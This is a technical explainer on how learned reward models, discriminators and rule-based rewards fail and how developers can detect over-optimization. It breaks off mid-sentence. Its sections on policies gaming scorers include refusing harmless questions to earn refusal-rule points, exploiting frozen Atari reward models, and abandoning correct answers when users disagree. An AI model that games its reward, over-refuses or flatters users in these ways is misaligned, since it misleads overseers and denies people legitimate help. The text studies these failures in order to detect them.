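Even with labels, a trivial classifier can look good if one class is rare. If 99% of a dataset is negative, a classifier that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, so this classifier gets (0% + 100%)/2, or 50%. The table compares it with one that catches 80% of the positives and wrongly flags 5% of the negatives.

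| Classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Share of flagged cases that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "negative" | 99.0% | 50.0% | No flagged cases |
| Catches 80%, flags 5% of negatives | 94.9% | 87.5% | 13.9% |

The useful classifier has the lower accuracy. Balanced accuracy ranks the classifiers correctly but does not show that six out of seven flagged cases are false alarms, so developers also need the last column.

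The reference value for the loss changes too. The best constant probability is the share of positives, here 0.01, which gives an average log loss of only 0.056. A drop in training loss from 0.69 to 0.06 may therefore show only that the classifier has learned the base rate.

A classifier that never predicts "positive" has not necessarily collapsed. If it gives every positive case a probability of 0.2 and every negative case 0.005, its balanced accuracy at the usual cutoff of 0.5 is 50%, but a lower cutoff would separate the classes perfectly. The spread of its probabilities distinguishes it from a constant classifier. When 1% of cases are positive, giving them 99 times the weight during training moves the best constant prediction to 0.5 and its loss to 0.69. This makes a constant solution easier to detect, but the model's probabilities no longer match the real frequencies.

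Pairwise data can be unbalanced in the order of the responses. If the chosen response always comes first, a model that reads both responses together can get every label right by always picking the first. Shuffling the order removes this solution, and a reward model that scores each response separately can't use it.

### The same scores for every prompt

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still lose information about how much the responses differ. Suppose annotators rank four responses to each prompt. For a factual question, one answer may be right and three wrong, so a good scorer would put one score far above the rest. For a poem request, all four may be almost equally good. The ranking loss uses only the order of the responses, so it is the same function of the four scores for both prompts. If the network is flexible enough to give each response any score, minimizing this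 loss produces the same four scores for both prompts, which is called reward collapse.

If scores must lie between 0 and 4, the Bradley-Terry loss summed over the six pairs is lowest when the four responses score about 4, 2.8, 1.2 and 0, for both the poem and the factual question. Without a limit, the scores keep growing, but their pattern still doesn't depend on the prompt. For a table with one free score per response, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that the ratio between any two gaps separating neighbouring scores approaches 1.

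Reward collapse resembles neural collapse, which occurs in classifiers that keep training long after they reach 100% training accuracy. The hidden states of all examples in a class contract toward a single point, and the points for different classes spread out symmetrically. In both cases, the network can fit the labels completely, so the loss function determines the final outputs and the differences between examples disappear. In reward collapse, a response's rank acts like its class.

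Ordinary pairwise training meets these conditions only in part. With one pair per prompt, the collapsed solution gives every training pair the same margin, whether the annotator found the choice obvious or very close. Reaching this solution requires fitting almost every label, which takes a large network and repeated passes over the data. The ten reward models of Wang, Zheng and colleagues were far from collapsing this way, since their average margins still contradicted about a quarter of the training labels.

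Accuracy can't reveal reward collapse, because a collapsed model still ranks responses correctly. A developer can compute the standard deviation of the scores within each prompt and compare factual questions with open-ended requests. If the standard deviations are nearly identical across training prompts but vary across held-out ones, the model has probably fitted the rankings too closely. In principle, a developer can avoid the problem by using a different function of the margin for different kinds of prompt, or by including the gap between two ratings in the loss, as Verhoeven and colleagues did for PRISM. Both methods need information that a ranking doesn't contain.

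### Discriminators that memorize the real examples

The discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) is a scorer whose dataset changes during training, because it trains alongside the generator whose images it scores. It learns to give real images positive outputs and generated images negative ones, while the generator learns to raise the outputs for its images. With few real images, the discriminator can memorize them and give negative outputs to all others, which leaves the generator nothing useful to learn from.

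In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), Karras, Aittala and colleagues trained networks on subsets of a collection of face photographs to show how discriminator overfitting develops. Image quality improved in the same way at first for every subset, then got worse, and the decline started earlier when there were fewer photographs. It began once the discriminator's outputs for real and generated images hardly overlapped. The discriminator began to give real images held out from training outputs similar to those it gave generated images.

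From these observations, Karras and colleagues derived two measures of overfitting:

$$r_v = \frac{\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{train}}]-\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{val}}]}{\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{train}}]-\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{gen}}]}, \qquad r_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}(D_{\mathrm{train}})\right]$$

Here $D$ is the discriminator's output, before any sigmoid, for training, held-out (validation) and generated images. Both measures are meant to run from 0 (no overfitting) to 1 (complete overfitting). If the outputs average 2 for training images, 0.5 for held-out images and −2 for generated images, $r_v$ is 1.5/4, or 0.375. If 80% of the training images have positive outputs and 20% have negative outputs, $r_t$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

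The second measure, $r_t$, needs no held-out images, which matters when data are scarce, but it is less specific. If the generator is bad, a discriminator that has memorized nothing can also give every training image a positive output. Then $r_t$ is 1, whereas $r_v$ is 0 because held-out images score as high as training images.

Karras and colleagues used $r_t$ to control how often the discriminator receives rotated, shifted, recoloured or otherwise altered images. The probability of each alteration starts at zero. Every four batches, the program raises it by a small fixed amount if $r_t$ is above 0.6 and lowers it if $r_t$ is below. The same alterations apply to real and generated images, so the generator can still learn to produce unaltered images as long as the probability stays below about 0.8.

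Using either measure to adjust the probability produced better images than the best fixed probability. With 2,000 photographs, however, the probability rose past the safe limit and quality still declined late in training. With the full 70,000 photographs and their mirror images, alterations only did harm, so a measure that can switch them off is also useful. *Deceive D* (2021) uses the same kind of measure to decide how often to present generated images to the discriminator as real.

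These formulas don't apply directly to reward models. The sign of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, so $r_t$ is meaningless, but the idea behind $r_v$ still applies. For example, if the average margin is 4 on training pairs and 1 on held-out pairs, three quarters of the training margin hasn't generalized.

### When the agent catches up with the expert

Adversarial imitation learning uses a discriminator as the reward for an agent, such as a simulated robot. The discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a state came from an expert's demonstrations and not from the agent, and the agent trains to look like the expert. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe how this reward can fail as the agent improves. Early on, the agent fails at the task, so the discriminator can tell the two apart by whether the task gets done. Once the agent also succeeds, the discriminator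 has to use details such as the lighting, and it can end up giving the agent low rewards whatever the agent does. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) considers the limiting case of a perfect agent, where the discriminator has only accidental details of the demonstrations left to learn.

Adding noise to the demonstrations makes them harder to memorize, and *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) found this helpful, especially with few demonstrations. Xu and Denil instead change the labels, treating the agent's data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures and estimating the loss on the failures by subtraction. Suppose half of the agent's data are successes, and the average loss for labelling data as failures is 1.2 on the agent's data and 2.0 on the demonstrations. The successes contribute half of 2.0, or 1.0, and the failures contribute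 the remaining 0.2.

This estimate introduces another trivial solution. A network that memorizes the demonstrations can make the subtracted part arbitrarily large and so lower the total loss without limit. Since a real loss can't be negative, Xu and Denil set a minimum for the estimate, at or slightly below zero. They report large improvements over ordinary adversarial imitation on a standard benchmark and two robot tasks. The method also needs a value for the share of successes, which changes as the agent improves.

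Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They found that extra regularization of the discriminator mattered only on the harder tasks, and that ordinary weight decay and dropout often worked as well as methods designed for adversarial training. The best learning rate for the discriminator could be more than a hundred times lower than the agent's.

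A discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere may have learned nothing, or it may be correct because the agent copies the expert perfectly and no discriminator could beat chance. Training a fresh discriminator and testing it on held-out demonstrations and new episodes helps distinguish these cases, because a capable discriminator should beat chance if real differences remain.

An agent can improve even when its discriminator is useless. A common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive. With $D = 0.5$ everywhere, the agent gets 0.69 per step, or 69 for falling over after 100 steps and 693 for staying upright for 1,000. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) identified this reward bias. Orsini and colleagues found that the positive reward did much better than the alternatives in tasks where longer episodes mean better behaviour. This suggests that much of the advantage came from the reward's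 sign. The advantage disappeared when they added an explicit final state, so that ending an episode no longer cut off the rewards. Replacing the discriminator with a constant and training again would directly measure how much of an agent's success comes from imitation.

Language-model developers face a related problem when they keep updating the scorer while the policy trains. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a hypothesis that this co-adaptation of scorer and policy is one of three sources of reward hacking.

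### Accurate scores that hardly differ

A fixed reward model can rank responses with perfect accuracy and still give nearly equal scores to those the policy is likely to produce. This is harmless for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking, but it can slow reinforcement learning, which also depends on the size of the score differences. Suppose a policy gives response A probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and otherwise gives response B, starting at $\theta = 0$, where the two are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ from there increases the expected score at the rate $(s_A - s_B)/4$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores. This rate is 0.25 if the scores are 1 and 0, but a hundred times lower if they are 0.01 and 0, even though the ranking is the same.

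*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Razin, Wang and colleagues, measures this flatness with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right]$$

They prove a lower bound on the time policy training takes to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. It holds for the true reward as well as the learned one. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

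Multiplying all scores by a constant greater than 1 raises their variance, so comparing variances makes sense only after putting the reward models on a common scale. Even on a common scale, if a model gives nonsense −10 and every sensible answer between 0.50 and 0.51, its scores vary widely over all possible text but hardly at all over what a decent policy writes. The same reward model could be useful for a weaker policy that often produces nonsense.

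To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against seven scorers for up to six epochs. Five were reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. The other two were ArmoRM, which served as the gold scorer, and a flattened version of ArmoRM with the same rankings but smaller differences between scores. The table shows five of the seven.

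| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold score | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened gold score | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the flattened gold score raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training on the gold score itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. It correlated negatively with accuracy alone, but this is weak evidence because there were only seven scorers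 and one was deliberately made both perfectly accurate and flat. The advantage of the high-variance models faded with enough training, because the gold score stopped rising sooner under them and could fall.

High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good, since random scores can also vary widely. In a second experiment with public reward models, optimizing against the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most but didn't give the best true quality, because the model was inaccurate.

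A developer can check for flatness by sampling about ten responses per training prompt from the starting policy and computing the standard deviation of the scores within each prompt. Pooling scores across prompts would hide flatness. If one prompt's responses score 5.0 and 5.1 and another's score −5.0 and −4.9, the pooled standard deviation is about 5, but the deviation within each prompt is only 0.05. Some prompts should have no spread, such as an easy sum that the policy always gets right.

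### Trivial solutions for the policy

A scorer with well-spread scores can still have a trivial best policy. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that, without a KL penalty, always giving the same top-scoring response is optimal, even if many different responses tie for the top score. With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps tied responses in the same proportions as the starting model, but if the penalty is weak, small score differences can still make most alternatives rare. The average score doesn't show this loss of variety, but counting distinct responses per prompt does.

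Penalties added to the score can create trivial solutions too. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) uses "reward collapse" for a policy that stops reasoning, which is unrelated to the collapse of scores described above. The experiments rewarded correct answers for being short, with a weight of 0.3, and penalized incorrect answers for being long. On a problem it can't solve, a policy can then raise its score by giving a shorter wrong answer. Every penalty on incorrect answers eventually led to collapse, and even a weight of 0.01 did so by step 800. Without a penalty on incorrect answers, training stayed stable. The paper counts a run as collapsed only when reasoning falls below a set length (500 tokens on one set of mathematics problems) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 steps. Because both conditions are required, a policy that has only become concise doesn't count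 as a failure.

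## Comparing the learned score with an independent one as optimization proceeds

Developers can test for exploitation by periodically scoring the policy's outputs during optimization with a measure the optimizer never used. If the learned score keeps rising after the independent score starts to fall, the policy is exploiting errors in the learned model. This test is more general than counting distinct responses or tracking their length, which only catch failures that a developer already suspects.

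The sign of over-optimization is a peak in the independent score. A widening gap between the two scores is not enough to show it. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed with variance 1. Responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy are then only 1 point above average in true quality, because half of their apparent advantage is error. Gao and colleagues give the general rule: the real share of the advantage is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of the two variances. A proxy of this kind overstates the gain from the start, yet true quality never falls.

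### Atari games, where the true score is known

Video games have a built-in score that can serve as an independent measure. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, agents learned nine games from expert demonstrations and from preferences between clips about 1.7 seconds long. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the agents could not learn from it, and used it to evaluate them. In most runs, a program that stood in for a human annotator also used the score to choose between clips.

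Labelling normally continued throughout training, on clips of the agent's latest play. To test the finished reward models, the researchers froze the one from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing labels, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, its predicted reward rose dramatically while its game score collapsed. The published curves show only one run per game.

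The frozen models had worked well for the agents they were trained alongside. A new agent can reach situations that no labelled clip covered, and no one corrects the scores there. If labelling continues, an annotator can mark down an exploit as soon as it becomes common. The researchers saw no lasting exploitation when labelling continued, but the game score sometimes dropped temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. A developer who compares the scores only once could miss such a dip or mistake it for a permanent decline.

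### A large reward model in place of the annotators

Language tasks have no built-in score, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold scorer. They used it to score pairs of the policy's responses to the same prompt, and always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept a tenth for validation. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy's outputs against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

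To put different amounts of optimization on one axis, they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated the divergence from n alone:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 this is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84, so $d$ is about 1.35. The gold scores followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

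Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The best-of-n curve starts with slope $\alpha$, peaks at a height of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ when $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table shows this curve for the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
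|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, 16 samples achieve 90% of the best possible gain, and the gain would fall back to zero at about 24 million samples. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance. The formula can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

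Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula more strictly than their reinforcement learning formula. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it on samples up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curves to the early part of each run and extrapolated, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

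Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. For best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, so only $\beta$ had to change. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. With only two policy sizes, this is weak evidence that policy size doesn't affect where the peak occurs.

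The curves are averages over many prompts, and curves for single prompts are much more erratic. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). The best of 100 was about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). The gold scorer gave the pothole answer a higher score than the correct one. A proxy trained on the gold scorer's labels can learn this kind of error, which would count as success in this experiment.

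### Measuring the best-of-n curve cheaply

The best-of-n version of this test doesn't need a separate set of samples for each n. A developer can draw N responses per prompt once, give each one both scores, and average over every possible subset of size n. If the responses are sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, the i-th one wins in this share of the subsets:

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

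Suppose four responses have proxy scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and independent scores of 0, 2, 3 and 1, respectively. Among the six possible pairs, the response with a proxy score of 4 is the higher-scoring one in three, the response with 3 in two, and the response with 2 in one. The average independent score for n = 2 is therefore (3 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 2)/6, or about 1.83.

| n | Average proxy score | Average independent score |
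|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The independent score peaks at n = 2 while the proxy score keeps rising. Estimates are noisiest when n is close to N, because one response then decides most of the result for each prompt. The test takes little enough compute to run before any policy training, but it only covers text that the starting policy already produces, and reinforcement learning can move the policy well beyond that.

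### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimization.

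Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, and prove that under their assumptions the gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses, K the limit on KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. The logarithm comes from a fact about normal distributions, that the best of m independent draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. The developer can't reliably pick out a good response that no comparison covers.

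They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they found the highest average gold score for any n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for M. A linear fit in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the square root is not well established for that proxy. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ predicted significantly better than $\ln M$ when labels were noiseless. The returns from more comparisons are small in either case. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

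Aouad and colleagues saw the same trend when they added enough noise to flip about a third of the labels, whereas Gao and colleagues had used only noiseless labels. However, Aouad and colleagues trained no policies. In place of reinforcement learning, they reweighted the 8,192 stored responses to each prompt.

Their theory explains why gains level off, but not why true quality falls. The proxy in their proof equals the expected true quality given the data, so its average is right for any policy, and optimizing it harder can't lower expected true quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike the ones the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

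New labels on the policy's current outputs address that cause, as they did in Atari. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that $k$ rounds of relabelling, each covering a distance $d/k$, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 4$, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.2 to 4.0. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to stop holding when the rounds become too short.

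### Scorers that can stand in for the gold one

Outside such experiments, a developer can train a second reward model on preference data the proxy never saw, and use it only for evaluation. This detects errors that come from the proxy's particular sample of pairs, but not errors that both models share.

Suppose true quality has variance 1, and the proxy and a second scorer each add a shared error and an error of their own, each with variance 0.5. Among responses that the proxy scores 2 points above average, true quality is on average 1 point higher and the shared error 0.5 points higher. The second scorer's average gain is 1.5 points, so it removes only half of the proxy's 1-point overestimate. If optimization later increases the shared error at the expense of quality, the second score can keep rising along with the proxy score.

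Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not transfer to real settings. Such correlation appeared in the five reward models that all favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. Training the second scorer on separate data therefore helps most when the data also come from different annotators and response models, and when the scorer starts from a different base model. The second scorer no longer works as a check if it joins an ensemble that the policy trains on. Even choosing the best of twenty checkpoints by its score favours checkpoints that it scores too highly, so the final estimate needs fresh prompts and preferably another judge.

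Having people compare outputs periodically avoids errors peculiar to reward models, but comparisons with the starting policy can miss the decline. On the best-of-n curve, the optimized outputs still beat the starting policy until $d$ reaches twice its value at the peak. Comparing each checkpoint with an earlier one shows the decline sooner, but it takes more judgements because the differences are smaller. With 400 comparisons, a win rate of 55% is only two standard errors above a tie.

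Human evaluators can also make the same errors as the proxy, since people like them labelled its training data. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The users who preferred the flattering GPT-4o update in trials made a similar mistake. In the Atari experiments, human labels failed in Montezuma's Revenge partly because the annotators penalized the character's death, which the game score does not. More labels from the same people would not have fixed this, because their goal differed from the one the score measures.

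A program can check tasks with verifiable answers, such as arithmetic or code with tests. This takes little compute, and style doesn't affect the result. But the program usually checks only the final answer, and a fault in the code that extracts this answer affects every result. If the proxy also rewards the final answer, both miss the same faults in the reasoning. A policy can improve on verifiable tasks while getting worse at everything else the proxy scores, so the check is weak evidence of performance on those other tasks.

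### Measured gaps when the reward is a rule

The same comparison works when the reward is a formula rather than a learned model. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as the independent judge.

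Most of the rewards were rules. The simplest one checked for phrases such as "I cannot" and combined the result with a label for the question's risk. It gave 3 points for refusing a risky question and took away 3 for answering it. For a harmless question, it gave only 1.5 points for answering and took away 1.5 for refusing. On ambiguous questions, which some runs included, refusing earned more than answering. A second rule removed that advantage and added points for words that also appeared in a reference answer. The table shows results without ambiguous questions. The judge's score runs from 0 to 10.

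| Model and reward | Change in the judge's score | Outputs judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, refusal rule | −0.98 | 42.6% |
| 32 billion, refusal rule | −0.64 | 18.3% |
| 2 billion, with reference words | +0.21 | 25.5% |
| 32 billion, with reference words | +0.22 | 11.9% |

With the refusal rule, the 2-billion-parameter model's reward rose throughout training while the judge's score fell. With reference words, the average score improved, but the judge still rated 40% of the small model's responses and 26% of the large model's lower than before. Scores for individual prompts are therefore worth keeping even when the average looks good.

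Yao and colleagues also propose measuring the share of hacking among outputs whose reward rose during training. This share often exceeded the overall share of hacking, which they take as proof that training creates new failures. The measure doesn't establish this, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier response was also a failure. Their reward deducts 0.01 points per word, so if the model refuses a harmless question both before and after training, a slightly shorter refusal counts as hacking with a higher reward, even though the failure isn't new. The fall in the judge's score is better evidence, because that score compares responses from before and after training.

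In another experiment, which used questions about charts, the reward checked only the format of the response. The reward grew to 4.7 times its initial value, and accuracy to 1.1 times. These ratios exaggerate the contrast, because accuracy could not have grown 4.7-fold unless it started below about 21%, and adding a constant to the reward would change its ratio without changing the training. Accuracy rose, so by that measure the training was inefficient rather than over-optimized. But the judge's score fell. Independent measures can disagree about whether quality has fallen because a response can give the right answer and still invent details of the chart.

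In one chart experiment, the judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, was not independent because it also supplied part of the training reward. The rate of hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%, which Yao and colleagues credit to reliable checking of visual evidence. But a policy trained to satisfy a judge should do better with that judge even if the policy has not otherwise improved. A keyword check raised the rate by 2 to 3 points at every model size, but this was on the safety questions, so the two results differ in task as well as method of checking.

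*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes runs on one or a few GPUs, again with programs computing the reward. In one run, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When the reward rises and the evaluation score falls, Verma recommends first checking each reward component separately and auditing the policy's behaviour. Checking components is easier with a rule-based reward than with a learned reward model, which gives a single score with no labelled parts.

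Verma also reports that a ranking based on 36 evaluation samples changed when he expanded the evaluation to 500. This is unsurprising, because at an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and about 2 with 500. An evaluation on 36 samples could miss a real 10-point drop in a policy's accuracy, or show one by chance.

### Why KL divergence alone is a poor alarm

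Developers can track KL divergence without any judge, and for one optimization method and one proxy, a fixed limit on it could serve as a warning, because the gold score peaks at a fairly consistent divergence. But developers need an independent score to find that peak, and the peak moves when the proxy's size or data changes. The result of Aouad and colleagues implies that the useful limit grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

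A limit on divergence from the starting policy found with best-of-n sampling doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to improve the gold score and to over-optimize. Best-of-n sampling stays close to the starting policy because its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, each step builds on the previous one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

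Divergence also measures how much the outputs have changed regardless of the effect on quality. Suppose a policy opens its responses with "Sure" or "Certainly" equally often, and training makes it always use "Sure". The divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, but quality is the same. Suppose instead that training raises the frequency of a nonsensical phrase that the proxy overrates from 0.1% to 10% of responses. The divergence is only 0.37, even though one response in ten now contains nonsense. An alarm set at 0.5 would be triggered only by the harmless change.

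Adding a KL penalty to the reward doesn't solve this. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on the divergence reached. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. At the same divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. Yao and colleagues' policies learned to refuse harmless questions despite a KL penalty of strength 0.04.

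Logging the divergence is still useful for plotting the proxy and independent scores against it and for deciding when to measure them. If it suddenly grows faster, that is a good reason to score a fresh batch of outputs immediately, but slow, steady growth does not justify skipping the next check.

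## Warning signs when no independent score is available

Developers often have only the scorer they are training against, so they can't directly observe a drop in true quality. They can, however, watch for conditions in which the scorer is likely to be wrong. For example, several reward models may start to give conflicting scores, or the policy may start producing responses unlike any it produced before.

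### Disagreement between reward models

Reward models that differ only in their random seeds mostly agree on familiar responses. On unfamiliar ones, the training data constrain the scores less and the models can diverge. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five such models and combined their scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ in three ways:

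$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\mathrm{var}} = \bar r - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The first is the mean, the second is the worst case, and the third subtracts a penalty for the variance among the models. The table applies them to three invented responses, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
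|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Exploits one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Exploits all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The mean prefers the second response to the good answer, and the two conservative scores do not. All three put the last response first.

Bradley-Terry training leaves the level of each model's scores arbitrary, so the scores need a common level before comparison. If one model scores everything 5 points lower than the others, the worst-case score is always that model's. The scale matters too, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

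Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They ran the experiment with clean labels and again with a quarter of the labels flipped. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, optimizing either conservative score did not lead to over-optimization, but optimizing the ensemble mean did when labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the single models' average with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the conservative scores reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate it, which noticeably lowered final quality.

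These results support using disagreement as a remedy. Judging it as a warning sign requires looking at how the variance changed during training. When the policy trained on the mean score, the variance rose almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. It started much higher with noisy labels, so a fixed cutoff would not suit both cases, and each run needs to be compared with its own starting value.

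Variance can also rise for a harmless reason. Suppose one model's scores are always 1.5 times another's. If the policy moves from a response scored 2 and 3 to one scored 4 and 6, the variance quadruples, although the two models rank all responses identically. Comparing how the models rank responses to the same prompt avoids this false alarm. Low variance is uninformative once the policy trains on a variance penalty. With this penalty and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%, but a policy can keep it low by finding responses that all the models overrate equally.

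Validation loss could not replace the ensemble. Among the 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss resisted over-optimization in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses did not. Choosing the checkpoint or seed with the lowest loss can therefore yield a less robust scorer. However, there were only five models and their losses differed only slightly, so this doesn't show that validation loss never matters.

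Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) replied in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Models with the same pretraining share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right. The five models in each ensemble above also trained on the same pairs, and differed only in the reward head's starting weights and the order of the data.

Later results fit this objection. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues measured how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the rate was 34.1% before reinforcement learning, 67.6% after training on one reward model and 49.8% after training on the average of several. Averaging prevented only about half of the increase. This comparison doesn't test the worst-case score,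 but no way of combining the scores can correct an error that every model makes to the same degree.

### Responses far from where the policy started

A single scorer can also give a warning if its hidden states separate the policy's new responses from those it wrote before training. Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM* (2024), built a reward model for this purpose with an information bottleneck, which limits how much the hidden state can retain about the response. For each response $x$, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every number in a vector $z$, draws $z$ at random from those distributions, and computes the score $g(z)$ with a small additional network. The loss is

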